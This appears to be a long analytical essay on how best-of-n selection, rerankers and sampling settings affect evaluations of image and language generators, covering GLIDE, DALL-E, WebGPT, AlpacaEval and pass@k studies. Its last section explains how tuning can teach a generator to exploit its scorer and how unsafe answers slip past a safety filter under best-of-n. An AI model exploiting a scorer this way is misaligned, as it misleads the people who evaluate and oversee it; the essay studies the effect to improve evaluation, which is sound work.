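A test of a whole system supports claims about that system, but researchers often go on to credit the model inside it. Ramesh and colleagues concluded that scale improves a generator's ability to handle new tasks, and cited its performance against earlier, specialized models. In the human comparison, DALL-E differed from DF-GAN in size, training data, design and selection, so the result could not isolate the effect of scale. Yu and colleagues had better grounds for their claim that scale matters, because both sizes of Parti used the same scorer and the same number of candidate images.

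Company announcements also credit models with results that depend on the surrounding software. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* credits the model with the best performance on SWE-bench Verified and leaves that software to an appendix. When the coding company Trae used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its agent resolved 60.6% to 62.6% of issues in single attempts, while its full system resolved 70.6%. Trae accurately presented the higher score as its own achievement, since the model's weights were the same in both cases.

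How well a defender can answer this objection depends on where the selector comes from. Meena ranks replies by its own probabilities, so the ranking needs only the trained weights and is close to an ordinary sampling rule. LaMDA's ratings also come from its own weights, though tuning made them useful. If "the model" means everything the weights can do, both results are about the model. CLIP and Anthropic's scoring model are separate networks, so a defender can claim only that the combination of generator and selector won. R&D World read the Sonnet 4.5 scores this way, describing 82.0% as several tries with the best one picked and 77.2% as the more conservative baseline.

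The narrower claim also complicates later comparisons. When OpenAI tested its image model GLIDE against DALL-E, for example, it had to decide whether DALL-E should keep its reranker.

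## The case for judging single draws

*GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) tested its model against DALL-E with and without DALL-E's reranker. The GLIDE model had no reranker, so judges always saw a single draw from it. A stricter rule would drop selection for both models, because a claim that training improved a generator is about what the generator itself produces.

### What single draws measure

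If two generators run with the same settings and nobody selects among their outputs, a difference in quality can come only from the weights or from chance. With selection, it can also come from the scorer's preferences and the number of candidates. Applying the same selection to both generators doesn't fully solve this, because best-of-n shows judges only the upper end of each generator's range. If tuning left average quality unchanged but made it 20% more variable, judges comparing single draws would split evenly. But if a perfect scorer picked the best of 64 from each generator, the tuned one would win about 75% of the time, even though its typical image is no better and its worst images are worse.

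Single draws also match the way many people use a generator, which is to enter a prompt and accept the result. GLIDE needed 15 seconds per image on one high-end graphics processor, so a user who wanted the best of 256 images would have waited more than an hour.

Single draws are also better for judging safety because they show failures as often as the generator makes them. If 20 of 1,000 random outputs are harmful, the failure rate is about 2%, give or take 0.9 points, and a developer can expect roughly 20,000 harmful outputs in a million similar uses. Selected outputs don't allow that forecast for anyone who runs the generator alone, because the scorer may have removed failures. OpenAI published the weights of a small version of GLIDE, for example, and anyone who downloads them can run them with any scorer or none.

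### Uncurated grids and acceptance rates

Image researchers promised unselected samples long before reward models became common. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced the GAN, which trains an image generator against a second network that learns to tell its images from real ones. In a caption, the researchers describe their samples as "fair random draws, not cherry-picked".

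Later papers called such grids "uncurated", but the label did not mean that the images were typical of the generator's unmodified output. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, printed an uncurated grid of faces from their generator, StyleGAN, using the truncation trick, which keeps the generator's random input away from extreme values. This makes the images better on average but more alike. They disclosed the trick in the caption and computed all their Fréchet Inception Distances (FIDs) without it. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, call trading variety for average quality in this way "highly desirable" for showing uncurated results.

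In *HYPE*, Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) showed people 50 real and 50 generated faces and counted how many they misjudged. People misjudged 27.6% of the images when the generated faces were sampled with truncation and 19.0% without it, although the StyleGAN weights were the same. With another generator, BigGAN, truncation made no clear difference. An uncurated grid rules out picking among finished images, but its quality still depends on the sampling settings.

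Researchers who did pick among finished images began to report how many they kept. In *Generating Diverse High-Fidelity Images with VQ-VAE-2*, Razavi, van den Oord and Vinyals (2019) generated pictures of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They scored the pictures with an image classifier and kept those it rated most likely to belong to the requested category. This improved the FID from about 30 to about 10 (lower is better). They called the method rejection sampling, using the term loosely, and also applied it to a competing model, BigGAN-deep.

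Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, gave this practice a standard measure, the acceptance rate. If the classifier keeps the best m of n images, the rate is m/n, so 1.0 means no selection and 0.05 means keeping one image in 20. They reported results for their own generator, VQGAN, at several rates. *Vector-quantized Image Modeling with Improved VQGAN* (2021) did the same for a successor, ViT-VQGAN, and *MaskGIT* (2022) compared its generator with VQGAN at the same rate. The table also gives the Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier assigns labels with high confidence and the labels are varied.

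| Generator | Acceptance rate | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-VAE-2 | 1.0 | About 45 | About 31 |
| VQ-VAE-2 | Not available | About 330 | About 10 |
| BigGAN | 1.0 | 168.6 | 7.53 |
| VQGAN | 1.0 | 70.6 | 17.04 |
| VQGAN | 0.5 | 125.5 | 10.26 |
| VQGAN | 0.25 | 188.6 | 7.35 |
| VQGAN | 0.05 | 304.8 | 5.88 |
| VQGAN | 0.005 | 402.7 | 6.59 |
| ViT-VQGAN | 1.0 | 175.1 | 4.17 |
| ViT-VQGAN | 0.5 | 227.4 | 3.04 |
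| MaskGIT | 0.05 | 355.6 | 4.02 |
| Real photographs | 1.0 | 234.0 | 1.62 |

Whether VQGAN beats BigGAN on FID depends on VQGAN's acceptance rate. Without selection, VQGAN's FID is far worse than BigGAN's. When the classifier keeps one VQGAN image in four, VQGAN's FID improves to 7.35, slightly better than BigGAN's with every image kept. If a paper reported only the 7.35, readers would credit the generator with an improvement that came from the classifier. ViT-VQGAN's advantage over VQGAN is much more secure, because its unselected images have a better FID than VQGAN's images do when the classifier keeps only the best one in 20.

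VQGAN's Inception Scores show why an unselected result is worth having even when the selected one looks excellent. At an acceptance rate of 0.05, its images score well above real photographs without being better than them, because the score rises with a classifier's confidence and a classifier had just picked the images it was most confident about. This is the metric interference that Pombal and colleagues describe. At 0.005, the Inception Score kept rising while the FID got worse, probably because such severe selection left too little variety.

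### GLIDE's single draws against DALL-E

OpenAI trained GLIDE and DALL-E on the same captioned images with roughly the same amount of computation. GLIDE's main network is less than a third of DALL-E's size. Judges compared one image from each system and decided which was more photorealistic or which matched the caption better. Each percentage below is GLIDE's win rate over 1,000 comparisons, with ties counted as half.

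| Treatment | DALL-E's temperature | Photorealism | Caption match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 1.0 | 91% | 83% |
| No reranking | 0.85 | 84% | 80% |
| DALL-E reranked | 1.0 | 89% | 71% |
| DALL-E reranked | 0.85 | 87% | 69% |
| DALL-E reranked, GLIDE blurred | 1.0 | 72% | 63% |
| DALL-E reranked, GLIDE blurred | 0.85 | 66% | 61% |

The reranker was CLIP, which Ramesh and colleagues had used to pick DALL-E's best image out of 512. Nichol and colleagues report using 256 candidates for their sample images, and presumably used the same number in the human test. In the last two rows, GLIDE's images were blurred to match DALL-E's. DALL-E builds an image out of discrete codes, and the network that turns the codes back into pixels loses fine detail, so GLIDE's images went through that network too.

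The paper's introduction quotes the 87% and 69%, from a comparison in which only DALL-E had selection. A win under a handicap is convincing because it sets a lower bound. If reranking helps DALL-E, GLIDE's lead without reranking must be at least as large as its lead with it. On caption match it was, at 80% against 69%. Readers may also suspect developers of arranging a test to suit their new model, and here the arrangement favoured the old one. (A handicapped loss would have been much less useful, since nobody could tell whether the handicap or the model had caused it.)

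The lower bound holds only if reranking puts GLIDE at a disadvantage, and on photorealism it hardly did. Reranking cut GLIDE's win rate by two points at the higher temperature and raised it by three at the lower one, and chance could just about explain either change. On caption match, it cut the rate by 12 points at the higher temperature and 11 at the lower one.

One reason for the difference is that CLIP learned to tell which caption belongs to which image, so its score measures caption match much more directly than realism. The best-of-n formula used earlier gives a rough estimate of how well CLIP's score correlates with the judges' view. With 256 candidates, the shift in caption match implies a correlation of just under 0.2, about half of what ImageReward achieved on overall preference. For photorealism, the correlation is about zero.

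A second reason is that CLIP had no sharp images to choose from, because all of DALL-E's candidates came through the same blurry decoder. When GLIDE's images were given the same blur, its win rate fell by 17 and 21 points on photorealism, but by only 8 on caption match. Much of GLIDE's lead in realism therefore came from sharpness, which DALL-E could not have gained by generating more images.

### One draw against the best of five

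*VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) also compared single draws from its own system with rivals' images that were each picked by hand as the best of five. People rated, from 1 to 5, how well the images matched 12 prompts. VQGAN-CLIP needs no training. It starts from random noise and adjusts VQGAN's internal codes over 400 steps, each meant to improve the image's match to the prompt, as measured by CLIP.

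| System | Images shown | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| VQGAN-CLIP | One draw | 4.6 |
| GLIDE, guided by CLIP | Best of five | 3.3 |
| minDALL-E | Best of five | 2.7 |
| GLIDE, classifier-free guidance | Best of five | 2.3 |

VQGAN-CLIP had the highest rating on 11 of the 12 prompts, so selection can't explain its lead, but the choice of models and prompts could. OpenAI had refused the researchers access to the full GLIDE and DALL-E, and they tested an independent imitation of DALL-E and the small public GLIDE, whose developers had removed pictures of people from its training data. The researchers also used only 12 prompts, which they chose using their experience with this kind of model. The handicap makes the result stronger against the models they tested, but doesn't show that VQGAN-CLIP would beat the full versions.

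The test also shows that the single-draw rule doesn't account for all the help a scorer can give, because it counts only finished outputs. VQGAN-CLIP made one image per prompt, but it used a scorer to adjust that image 400 times before anyone saw it.

### Settings chosen with a scorer

The main objection to treating single draws as a pure test of the weights is that a scorer can influence ordinary generators too. Every draw depends on settings such as temperature and guidance, and developers may have chosen those settings with a scorer.

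Sampling settings greatly affect the quality of single draws. Nichol and colleagues had people compare GLIDE's images with and without guidance and summarized the votes as Elo ratings, where the gap between two ratings gives the expected win rate. By these ratings, guided images should win 73% of the time on photorealism and 78% on caption match. Both sides were single draws from one model, yet the 73% equals the win rate Xu and colleagues got by picking the best of 64 images with ImageReward. Esser and colleagues cut VQGAN's FID from 29.20 to 15.98 without rejecting any images, by restricting the model to the 250 most likely codes at each step.

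OpenAI used a scorer to choose sampling settings for its next image model, DALL-E 2. In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) fitted a simple model to 15,000 comparisons from their earlier human evaluations to predict which of two images a person would prefer. They used it in place of human ratings of photorealism to test many sampling settings for DALL-E 2 and GLIDE, and kept the highest-scoring settings. People then compared the two systems at those settings.

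Judges preferred DALL-E 2 to GLIDE 48.9% of the time on photorealism, 45.3% on caption match and 70.5% on diversity, each with a margin of error of about three points. Both systems had the same kind of search, so the comparison was more balanced than one between a tuned model and an untuned one. It may still have favored DALL-E 2, because the predictor works from CLIP's description of an image, and DALL-E 2 builds its images from such descriptions while GLIDE does not.

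DALL-E 2 also makes a selection within each draw. Its first stage turns the caption into a numerical description of an image. The version that produced these figures makes two descriptions and keeps the one closer to the caption by CLIP similarity. The next stage generates the image from that description, so even the single image a judge sees comes from a best-of-2 choice. Even with this selection, DALL-E 2 lost to GLIDE on caption match.

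A defender of single draws can answer that a scorer has much less control when it chooses a setting than when it chooses outputs. Picking one of 16 settings is a single four-bit choice that applies to every prompt, while picking the best of 256 images is a choice of up to eight bits, repeated for each prompt. Choosing a setting therefore can't make up for unlucky draws on particular prompts. This is a fair reply, but the gains from guidance show that a few bits of choice can improve results as much as a lot of selection.

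It is better to treat settings as a second factor alongside training. Nichol and colleagues rated a 300-million-parameter GLIDE and the full 3.5-billion-parameter model, each with and without guidance. This gives four conditions like those in the first section. The win rates below follow from their Elo ratings.

| Comparison | Photorealism | Caption match |
|---|---|---|
| Large against small, no guidance | 65% | 65% |
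| Large against small, both guided | 65% | 60% |
| Small with guidance against large without | 57% | 64% |

The larger model has a clear advantage when both models are treated the same, and the smaller model wins when only it has guidance. Equal treatment still allowed different guidance scales, 4 for the small model and 3 for the large one. Using the same scale for both could have favoured whichever model it suited better. A single-draw test supports a claim about training if both generators get the same search for settings and the developers say how they searched.

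### Selection behind an interface

Public arenas like Chatbot Arena take some of these choices away from developers. The arena requests the outputs, so a developer can't send in a few favourites. Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* says to use each model's default settings, as published in the documentation of the developer's interface or in the open-source code. Arena, which grew out of Chatbot Arena, has analysed more than four million prompts that its users wrote for image models. Video takes longer to generate, so some arenas make clips in advance from a fixed list of prompts for people to vote on.

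None of this shows what happens between the request and the reply. A developer's server could make four images, score them and return one, and the arena would receive a single image at default settings. Artificial Analysis labels some versions of a model "Modified", looking for signs such as distillation, missing controls and clearly worse output. Those would be signs of a version cut down to save money, but a version with hidden selection would look better than the plain model.

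Even a little selection could change the rankings. With a scorer as good as ImageReward was on Stable Diffusion, best-of-2 beats a single draw about 56% of the time, a gain of about 40 Elo points. On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* in late 2026, 42 points separate first place from fourth. The leading entry, GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, is labeled "(max)" and costs about 21 cents per image, against 6 cents for the model in fourth place. Generating extra candidates would raise a developer's costs, but so would a larger network or more steps per image, so a high price is weak evidence of selection. Response times are also weak evidence, because a server can make several images in parallel.

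If a model's weights are public, an arena can check whether the developer's interface returns selected images. It can run the weights itself, pair the resulting images with ones from the interface, and see whether voters split evenly. If the interface returned the best of four, its images should win about 61% of the time, and about 160 votes would usually be enough to detect this. With a closed model, the arena has no such images to compare against. The developer could also have tuned the model to produce the same improvement in a single draw, and it is very hard for outsiders to distinguish such tuning from selection.

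Arena's rules give some protection against companies that select outputs during testing and stop at launch. Companies may test several anonymous variants, but Arena marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. If a company used selection during the anonymous test and then dropped it to save money, the new votes should lower the score. If it keeps the selection, users get the selected images too, so the ranking fairly reflects the product, but the company can't use it to show that training improved the weights.

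## The case for applying the same selection to every system

An arena that can't rule out hidden selection could apply its own selection to every model. It would draw the same number of outputs from each system, use the same scorer to pick the best from each set, and show judges the picks. Supporters of this middle view accept that people often use generators with a scorer attached, but want a result they can credit to training. If selection helps every system equally, any lead that remains comes from the generators.

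### The argument for equal treatment

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) formally define this idea in *InfAlign*. Their "inference-time win rate" compares two models after applying the same procedure, such as best-of-4, to both. They point out that developers rarely use a tuned model without such a procedure. If customers will run a model with best-of-4, its developer needs to know how much a round of tuning improves the best of four outputs. Comparing single outputs would test the model in a way those customers don't use it. Applying best-of-4 to only the tuned model would attribute gains from selection to the tuning.

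Best-of-n is a reasonable procedure to standardize on. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that properly tuned best-of-n is computationally and statistically optimal for win rate, under mild conditions on the generator and scorer. But tuning includes choosing n, and the best n may differ between generators.

The common scorer should be the most accurate one available, even if nobody tuned a generator against it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a scorer that ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, although a less accurate one can be a better training target.

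*The Price of Format* (2025) applied the same selection to different ways of prompting chat models. For each of 805 instructions, a model wrote 32 answers under each type of prompt, and the same reward model picked the best of each 32. Simple prompts produced more varied answers than full chat templates, but the selected answers were worse. Picking the best of 32 should favour the more varied set, so this result is stronger evidence that simple prompts lead to worse answers.

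### When selection cancels

In the normal model from earlier sections, r is the correlation between score and quality, and mₙ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Generators can also differ in how much their quality varies. If σ is the standard deviation of a generator's quality, best-of-n raises its average quality by r × σ × mₙ. The tuned generator's lead over the base is then

lead with best-of-n = lead with single draws + mₙ × (r × σ for tuned − r × σ for base).

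Selection cancels only if r × σ is the same for both generators, and tuning can change either factor.

Suppose the scorer is perfect, so r = 1 for both the base and tuned generators. The base generator's output quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Tuning raises the mean to 0.3 but makes the outputs more alike, which lowers the standard deviation to 0.6.

| n for both generators | Average quality, base | Average quality, tuned | Win rate of tuned |
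|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 54% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 49% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.36 | 26% |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.71 | 10% |

Both generators get the same selection in every row, but the tuned one wins clearly at n = 1 and loses badly at n = 64 because the base generator's best outputs are better. A weaker scorer delays the reversal. If r is 0.37 for both generators, as estimated for ImageReward, the base generator overtakes the tuned one at about 30 draws instead of three.

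Selection can also make one of two equally good generators look better. Suppose the scorer's correlation with quality is 0.5 for one generator and 0.3 for the other. Judges who compare single draws prefer each generator equally often. When the scorer picks the best of n draws from each, the generator it rates more accurately wins 56% of comparisons at n = 4, 60% at n = 16 and 64% at n = 64. The scorer could be more accurate for one generator if it had learned only from that generator's outputs.

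A developer can apply the same selection to every system and still influence the result by choosing the scorer or the number of outputs it selects from. Xu and colleagues used the best of ten images from every generator, which would carry the same risk if ImageReward chose them.

### WebGPT with and without selection

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI compared tuning with and without selection. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based browser. The model searches, follows links and quotes passages, then writes an answer with references. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

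The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the browser, which is called behaviour cloning. They also had people compare about 21,500 pairs of model answers, and trained a reward model on about 16,000 of those comparisons. They then used the reward model for reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting from the cloned model, and for best-of-n with 4, 16 or 64 answers. They also combined the two methods, a condition missing from the ImageReward test.

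| First system (175 billion parameters) | Opponent | Preference for the first |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned, best-of-64 | Cloned, single draw | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning, single draw | Cloned, single draw | 58% |
| Reinforcement learning, with selection | Cloned, with selection | No clear gain |
| Cloned, best-of-64 | Human demonstrators | 56% |
| Cloned, best-of-64 | Top-voted Reddit answers | 69% |

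People slightly preferred the model tuned with reinforcement learning, but only without selection. Under the normal model, the 68% win rate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between the reward model's scores and quality. At that correlation, best-of-4 would win 58% of comparisons against a single draw, the same rate as the tuned model, so reinforcement learning helped about as much as choosing the best of four draws. If selection helped both models equally, the tuned model should still have won about 58% of comparisons when both used best-of-64. For its advantage to disappear at n = 64, r × σ (the correlation times the standard deviation of quality) must have fallen from 0.28 to about 0.16 during tuning.

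Nakano and colleagues suggest two reasons why the gains were not additive. Reinforcement learning and selection both optimized against the same reward model, which is easy to overoptimize, especially through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also reduced the entropy of the model's output, so the 64 attempts were less varied. Overoptimization would lower r and the loss of variety would lower σ, but the results don't show how much each contributed.

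They also offer possible reasons why selection did better than reinforcement learning. Making many attempts may help simply because it uses more computation. The web is unpredictable, and a model that makes 64 attempts can visit more sites and let the reward model score the results with hindsight. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from cloned models, with and without selection, so it may have been less reliable on answers from the reinforcement-learning model, which would be a real case of the second example above. Reinforcement learning also has more settings to get right.

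Tuning the cloned baseline's sampling temperature and training length closed much of the gap the researchers had originally seen between it and the reinforcement-learning model. Without that tuning, they would have reported a larger benefit from reinforcement learning.

The comparison with human writers shows a limit of the equal-selection rule. The writers used the same browser and followed similar criteria, but nobody asked them for 64 answers to each question. If their answers varied in quality about as much as the model's, a single answer from the cloned model would have won only about 38% of the time, instead of the 56% it won with selection. Nakano and colleagues conclude that human feedback was essential, because a model that only imitates people would not be expected to beat them. This is a fair conclusion about the whole system, but the feedback acted mainly through the selector,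 and the model that won 56% of the time was fine-tuned only by imitation.

For the comparison with Reddit, the researchers removed the references from the model's answers and hired new judges, who got minimal instructions. They consider the 69% result from this comparison less meaningful than the 56% result, partly because the model's answers differed in style from the Reddit answers, many of which had taken little effort.

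### Rankings that cross as draws increase

More recent evidence comes from mathematics and coding tests, where a program can check the answers. Researchers report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Best-of-k with a perfect scorer would solve the same share.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) compares the language model Qwen3-14B before and after reinforcement learning. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points and pass@4 through pass@16 by about 4.8 points, but pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) found a similar decline in pass@k at high k in a 7-billion-parameter coding model.

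The curves can cross when training concentrates a model's success on fewer problems. For example, on a test with two problems, the base model might solve each in 10% of attempts, while the tuned model solves the first in 60% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the tuned model leads by 30% to 10%. But it can never solve more than half of the test, and the base model overtakes it at seven attempts.

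*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) tracked these scores during training. In the first epoch, pass@1 rose while pass@k at the largest k fell sharply. After that, both rose slowly. The variety of the model's output also dropped quickly, then levelled off. How a tuned model compares with its base model under selection may therefore depend on when the developers stop training.

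A model can become more accurate without losing this much variety. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a hybrid that follows the reinforcement-learning model at a small number of decisions and the base model elsewhere. In one test, the hybrid solved 72.5% of problems within 256 attempts, against 68.3% for the base model and 66.8% for the reinforcement-learning model. On single attempts, it scored 27.2%, slightly below the reinforcement-learning model's 28.3%.

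Some tuned models keep their lead at every number of attempts (k). *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model stayed about 10% ahead of its starting point on a coding benchmark, from one attempt up to 1,024. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), tuned models had a clear lead on factual questions up to 64 attempts, but the lead narrowed towards 256.

A narrowing lead is weaker evidence of lost variety than the base model overtaking the trained one, because scores have to converge as they approach 100%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on a mathematics benchmark. With one attempt, the model trained with a curriculum scored 60.4% and the base model 49.8%. With 256 attempts, they scored 96.2% and 95.4%, when the largest possible lead over the base model was 4.6 points. The same study found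 that ordinary reinforcement learning gave less stable results at 256 attempts than the curriculum did.

Variety can also fall without changing the ranking, because a model that writes the same correct solution in fewer ways still solves the problem. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, 2026) compared two ways of training a model on problems with checkable answers. Correct solutions from the model trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, were 15% less varied in wording than those from the other model, but neither model was consistently ahead at pass@8 or pass@32 on grade-school mathematics.

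For open-ended writing, the effect of tuning on variety depends on which outputs are counted. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that models tuned to follow instructions produced significantly less varied text than their base models. DPO reduced variety much more than imitation of example answers did, and a further round of reinforcement learning had little effect. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that tuning increased variety when invalid outputs received no credit. The tuned models' high-quality outputs were more repetitive, but there were so many more of them that total variety still rose. The second measure is more relevant to best-of-n, because a good scorer filters out bad outputs.

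### Generators trained for selection

Nakano and colleagues proposed adapting reinforcement learning to improve the selected answer, and several groups have since done so. A developer who knows that a scorer will keep only the best of n outputs can train for a high maximum instead of a high average. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) does this by rewarding the best of a set of attempts, which preserves variety and helps the model solve more problems. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) derives the weight that each output should get when training for best-of-n. This weight equals the factor by which best-of-n makes the output more or less likely. Outputs outside the top range therefore barely affect training, and n − 1 failures carry no penalty as long as one attempt succeeds.

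Balashankar and colleagues developed a version for human preferences:

1. They draw 100 answers per prompt from the base model and replace each raw score with u, the share of those answers that it beats.
2. They transform u with an exponential function such as e¹⁰ᵘ, which puts most of the reward on the top few percent.
3. They run ordinary reinforcement learning on the transformed reward, with a drift penalty.

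The reward transformations that are best, or nearly best, for single draws are provably not the best for best-of-4. In experiments with best-of-4 applied to both methods, the new method beat the strongest existing one by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summaries. A larger language model judged the outputs, and it agreed with people's choices about 77% of the time. The best transformation also depended on n, with e⁵ᵘ doing better for best-of-2 and e¹⁰ᵘ for best-of-4.

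Single-draw tests can underrate a generator trained for best-of-n selection, in which a scorer picks the best of n outputs, because its training allowed failures that the scorer would remove. Applying the same selection to every system suits this generator better, but only if the test uses roughly the n it was trained for. No n is neutral when comparing a generator trained for single draws with one trained for best-of-4.

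*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a generator so that a single draw resembles the best of N from the original model, giving users the benefit of selection without extra draws. The paper shows that best-of-N is the ideal result of ordinary reinforcement learning when the reward is the logarithm of an output's rank among the base model's outputs. Training directly for a large N is difficult, so the method repeats a small step. Applying best-of-N to a generator that already imitates best-of-N is equivalent to best-of-N² from the original model, so two rounds with N = 2 aim at best-of-4.

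Applying the same selection to both systems can leave the win rate unchanged. Suppose training succeeds perfectly for N = 4, so that one output from the tuned generator is equivalent to the best of four from the base, and suppose the judges always agree with the scorer. The tuned generator then wins 4/5 of comparisons between single outputs. With best-of-16 on both sides, the comparison is equivalent to the best of 64 base outputs against the best of 16, so the tuned generator wins 64/80, which is also 80%. The win rate is the same for every n when both sides use best-of-n.

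Applying the same selection to both systems doesn't preserve the tuned generator's win rate when judges and the scorer disagree. If the scorer's correlation with people's judgments is 0.37, the tuned generator wins about 61% of comparisons with single draws and 56% when both sides use best-of-16. Each additional draw improves quality less, while the variation that the scorer can't detect stays the same.

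### Equal draws or equal cost

Another version of the rule matches total computation instead of n. This is fairer when one generator needs more computation per output, as the larger of the two Parti models did. Nakano and colleagues found that when a fixed amount of computation is divided between a larger model and more draws, a moderate amount of selection is usually best. They chose best-of-4 for their 760-million-parameter model, best-of-16 for the 13-billion one and best-of-64 for the largest, so a comparison at equal n would have taken some of the models off their most efficient setting.

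Researchers can also match methods on drift, which is how far each one moves the output distribution from the base generator's. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares tuning, selection and prompt changes under stated budgets, including one for drift. Best-of-64 can drift by at most 3.2 nats of Kullback–Leibler divergence, while tuning has no limit unless its developers impose one. But equal drift doesn't make two methods equivalent. Wahi notes that selection changes the shape of a distribution as well as its mean.

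Comparing two systems at equal cost helps a buyer choose between them on a fixed budget. But it doesn't equalize r × σ, so it can't isolate the effect of training any better than comparing them at equal n can.

### Best-of-n entries on AlpacaEval

Leaderboard maintainers have had to decide how to handle selected outputs from language models. *AlpacaEval* is an automatic leaderboard from the period when such entries began to appear. A model answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one it wrote earlier. Contributors could generate and submit their own answers, and the contribution rules didn't cover best-of-n, so they could submit selected answers to compete against the fixed reference answers.

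Snorkel AI, a data company, reported scores with and without best-of-16 selection in early 2024. Its base model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, had a win rate of 14.72%. The company generated five answers to each prompt, ranked them with a small scorer called PairRM, and used DPO to move the model towards the top answer and away from the bottom one. After three rounds, the model scored 30.22% and ranked third. With PairRM also picking the best of 16 answers, it scored 34.86% and ranked second.

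PairRM scored responses for training and also selected the final outputs. Tuning added 15.5 points without selection, and selection added another 4.6 to the tuned model. Snorkel AI gave no score for the base model with best-of-16 selection, so the effect of tuning when both models use the same selection is unknown.

The company also warned that the AI judge preferred longer answers and that PairRM might too. AlpacaEval's maintainers later adjusted win rates for length, as Snorkel AI had asked. According to Snorkel AI's *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we’re not there anymore)* (2024), this cut the selected entry's score from 34.9% to 30.0%, and by April the entry had fallen to 12th place, partly because newer models had overtaken it. The adjustment lowered the score by slightly more than selection had raised it, but it may have removed some gains from the tuning, which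 had also made the answers longer.

Length adjustment corrected for one preference that the scorer and judge shared, but it didn't put entries that used selection on equal terms with those that didn't. The published leaderboard has had no new results since December 2024, according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's glossary page.

To apply the same selection to every model, AlpacaEval's maintainers would have had to generate many answers per instruction from each one. They generated answers themselves for entries they marked "verified", but lacked the resources to do this for models outside the top five.

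## Whether filtering hides reward hacking or produces it

If a leaderboard sampled several outputs from every model and used the same scorer to choose which ones judges see, it would treat the models alike. But judges still wouldn't see the outputs the scorer rejected, which is a problem when the question is whether tuning led to reward hacking.

Selection hides failures that the scorer penalizes, because some other candidate usually beats them. But it also shows judges more of the failures that the scorer rewards, because one such failure among the candidates is enough to win.

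### A worked example

Suppose a tuned generator fails in 20% of single draws, and the scorer gives low scores to nine in ten of these failures. Then 18% of draws are failures with low scores, 2% are failures without low scores, and 80% are good outputs.

If the missed failures score like good outputs, the scorer in effect picks at random from the 82% of outputs that it hasn't marked down. The selected output is a failure 2/82 of the time, or 2.4%, and more draws don't change that. If the missed failures score above every good output, one of them is selected whenever any are among the n draws. The probability of that is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18% for ten draws and 73% for 64.

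| Draws per prompt | Failures shown if missed ones score like good outputs | Failures shown if missed ones score above good outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 18% |
| 64 | 2.4% | 73% |

(The figures for three draws include the small chance that all three are recognized failures.)

The total failure rate can be misleading. In the last column, judges see 18% failures with best-of-10 and 20% with single draws, but selection has removed nearly all the recognized failures and made missed failures nine times as common.

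More training against the same scorer could cut recognized failures from 18% to 4% while raising missed failures from 2% to 6%. The failure rate in single draws would halve from 20% to 10%. But if the missed failures score highest, the failure rate under best-of-10 would rise from 18% to 46%. The training would have improved the generator's typical output while also teaching it to exploit the scorer, and selection would make the exploit much easier to notice.

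Hidden reward hacking is more of a concern when the reward model that selects outputs differs from the one used in training. The generator may have learned to exploit the training reward model, but if the second model gives those exploits low scores, filtering removes them and judges see few signs of the hacking.

### The same answers ranked by two scorers

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a system that discards answers a safety model rejects and returns the highest-scoring answer that remains. The paper separates contamination, the unsafe answers that get past the safety model, from amplification, the increase in those answers' chance of being returned because of the ranking.

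A language model wrote 256 answers to each of 714 prompts from collections of harmful requests. Llama Guard filtered the answers for safety, a reward model called Beaver ranked them, and a separate classifier judged which were actually unsafe. The unsafe share of returned answers rose from 9.1% with one draw per prompt to 13.4% with 256. The researchers then replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept the answers, filter and safety labels the same. The unsafe share at 256 draws was 6.8%, lower than with a single draw.

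With either reward model, 1.6% of the returned answers were unsafe because no safe answer had passed the filter. The two models differed in how often an unsafe answer outscored the available safe ones, which happened 11.7% of the time with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. Selection therefore concentrated failures with Beaver and hid them with Skywork. A classifier labeled the answers safe or unsafe, and people might have labeled some differently, but the labels were the same for both reward models, so the opposite effects must come from how the models ranked the answers.

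### Over-optimization curves

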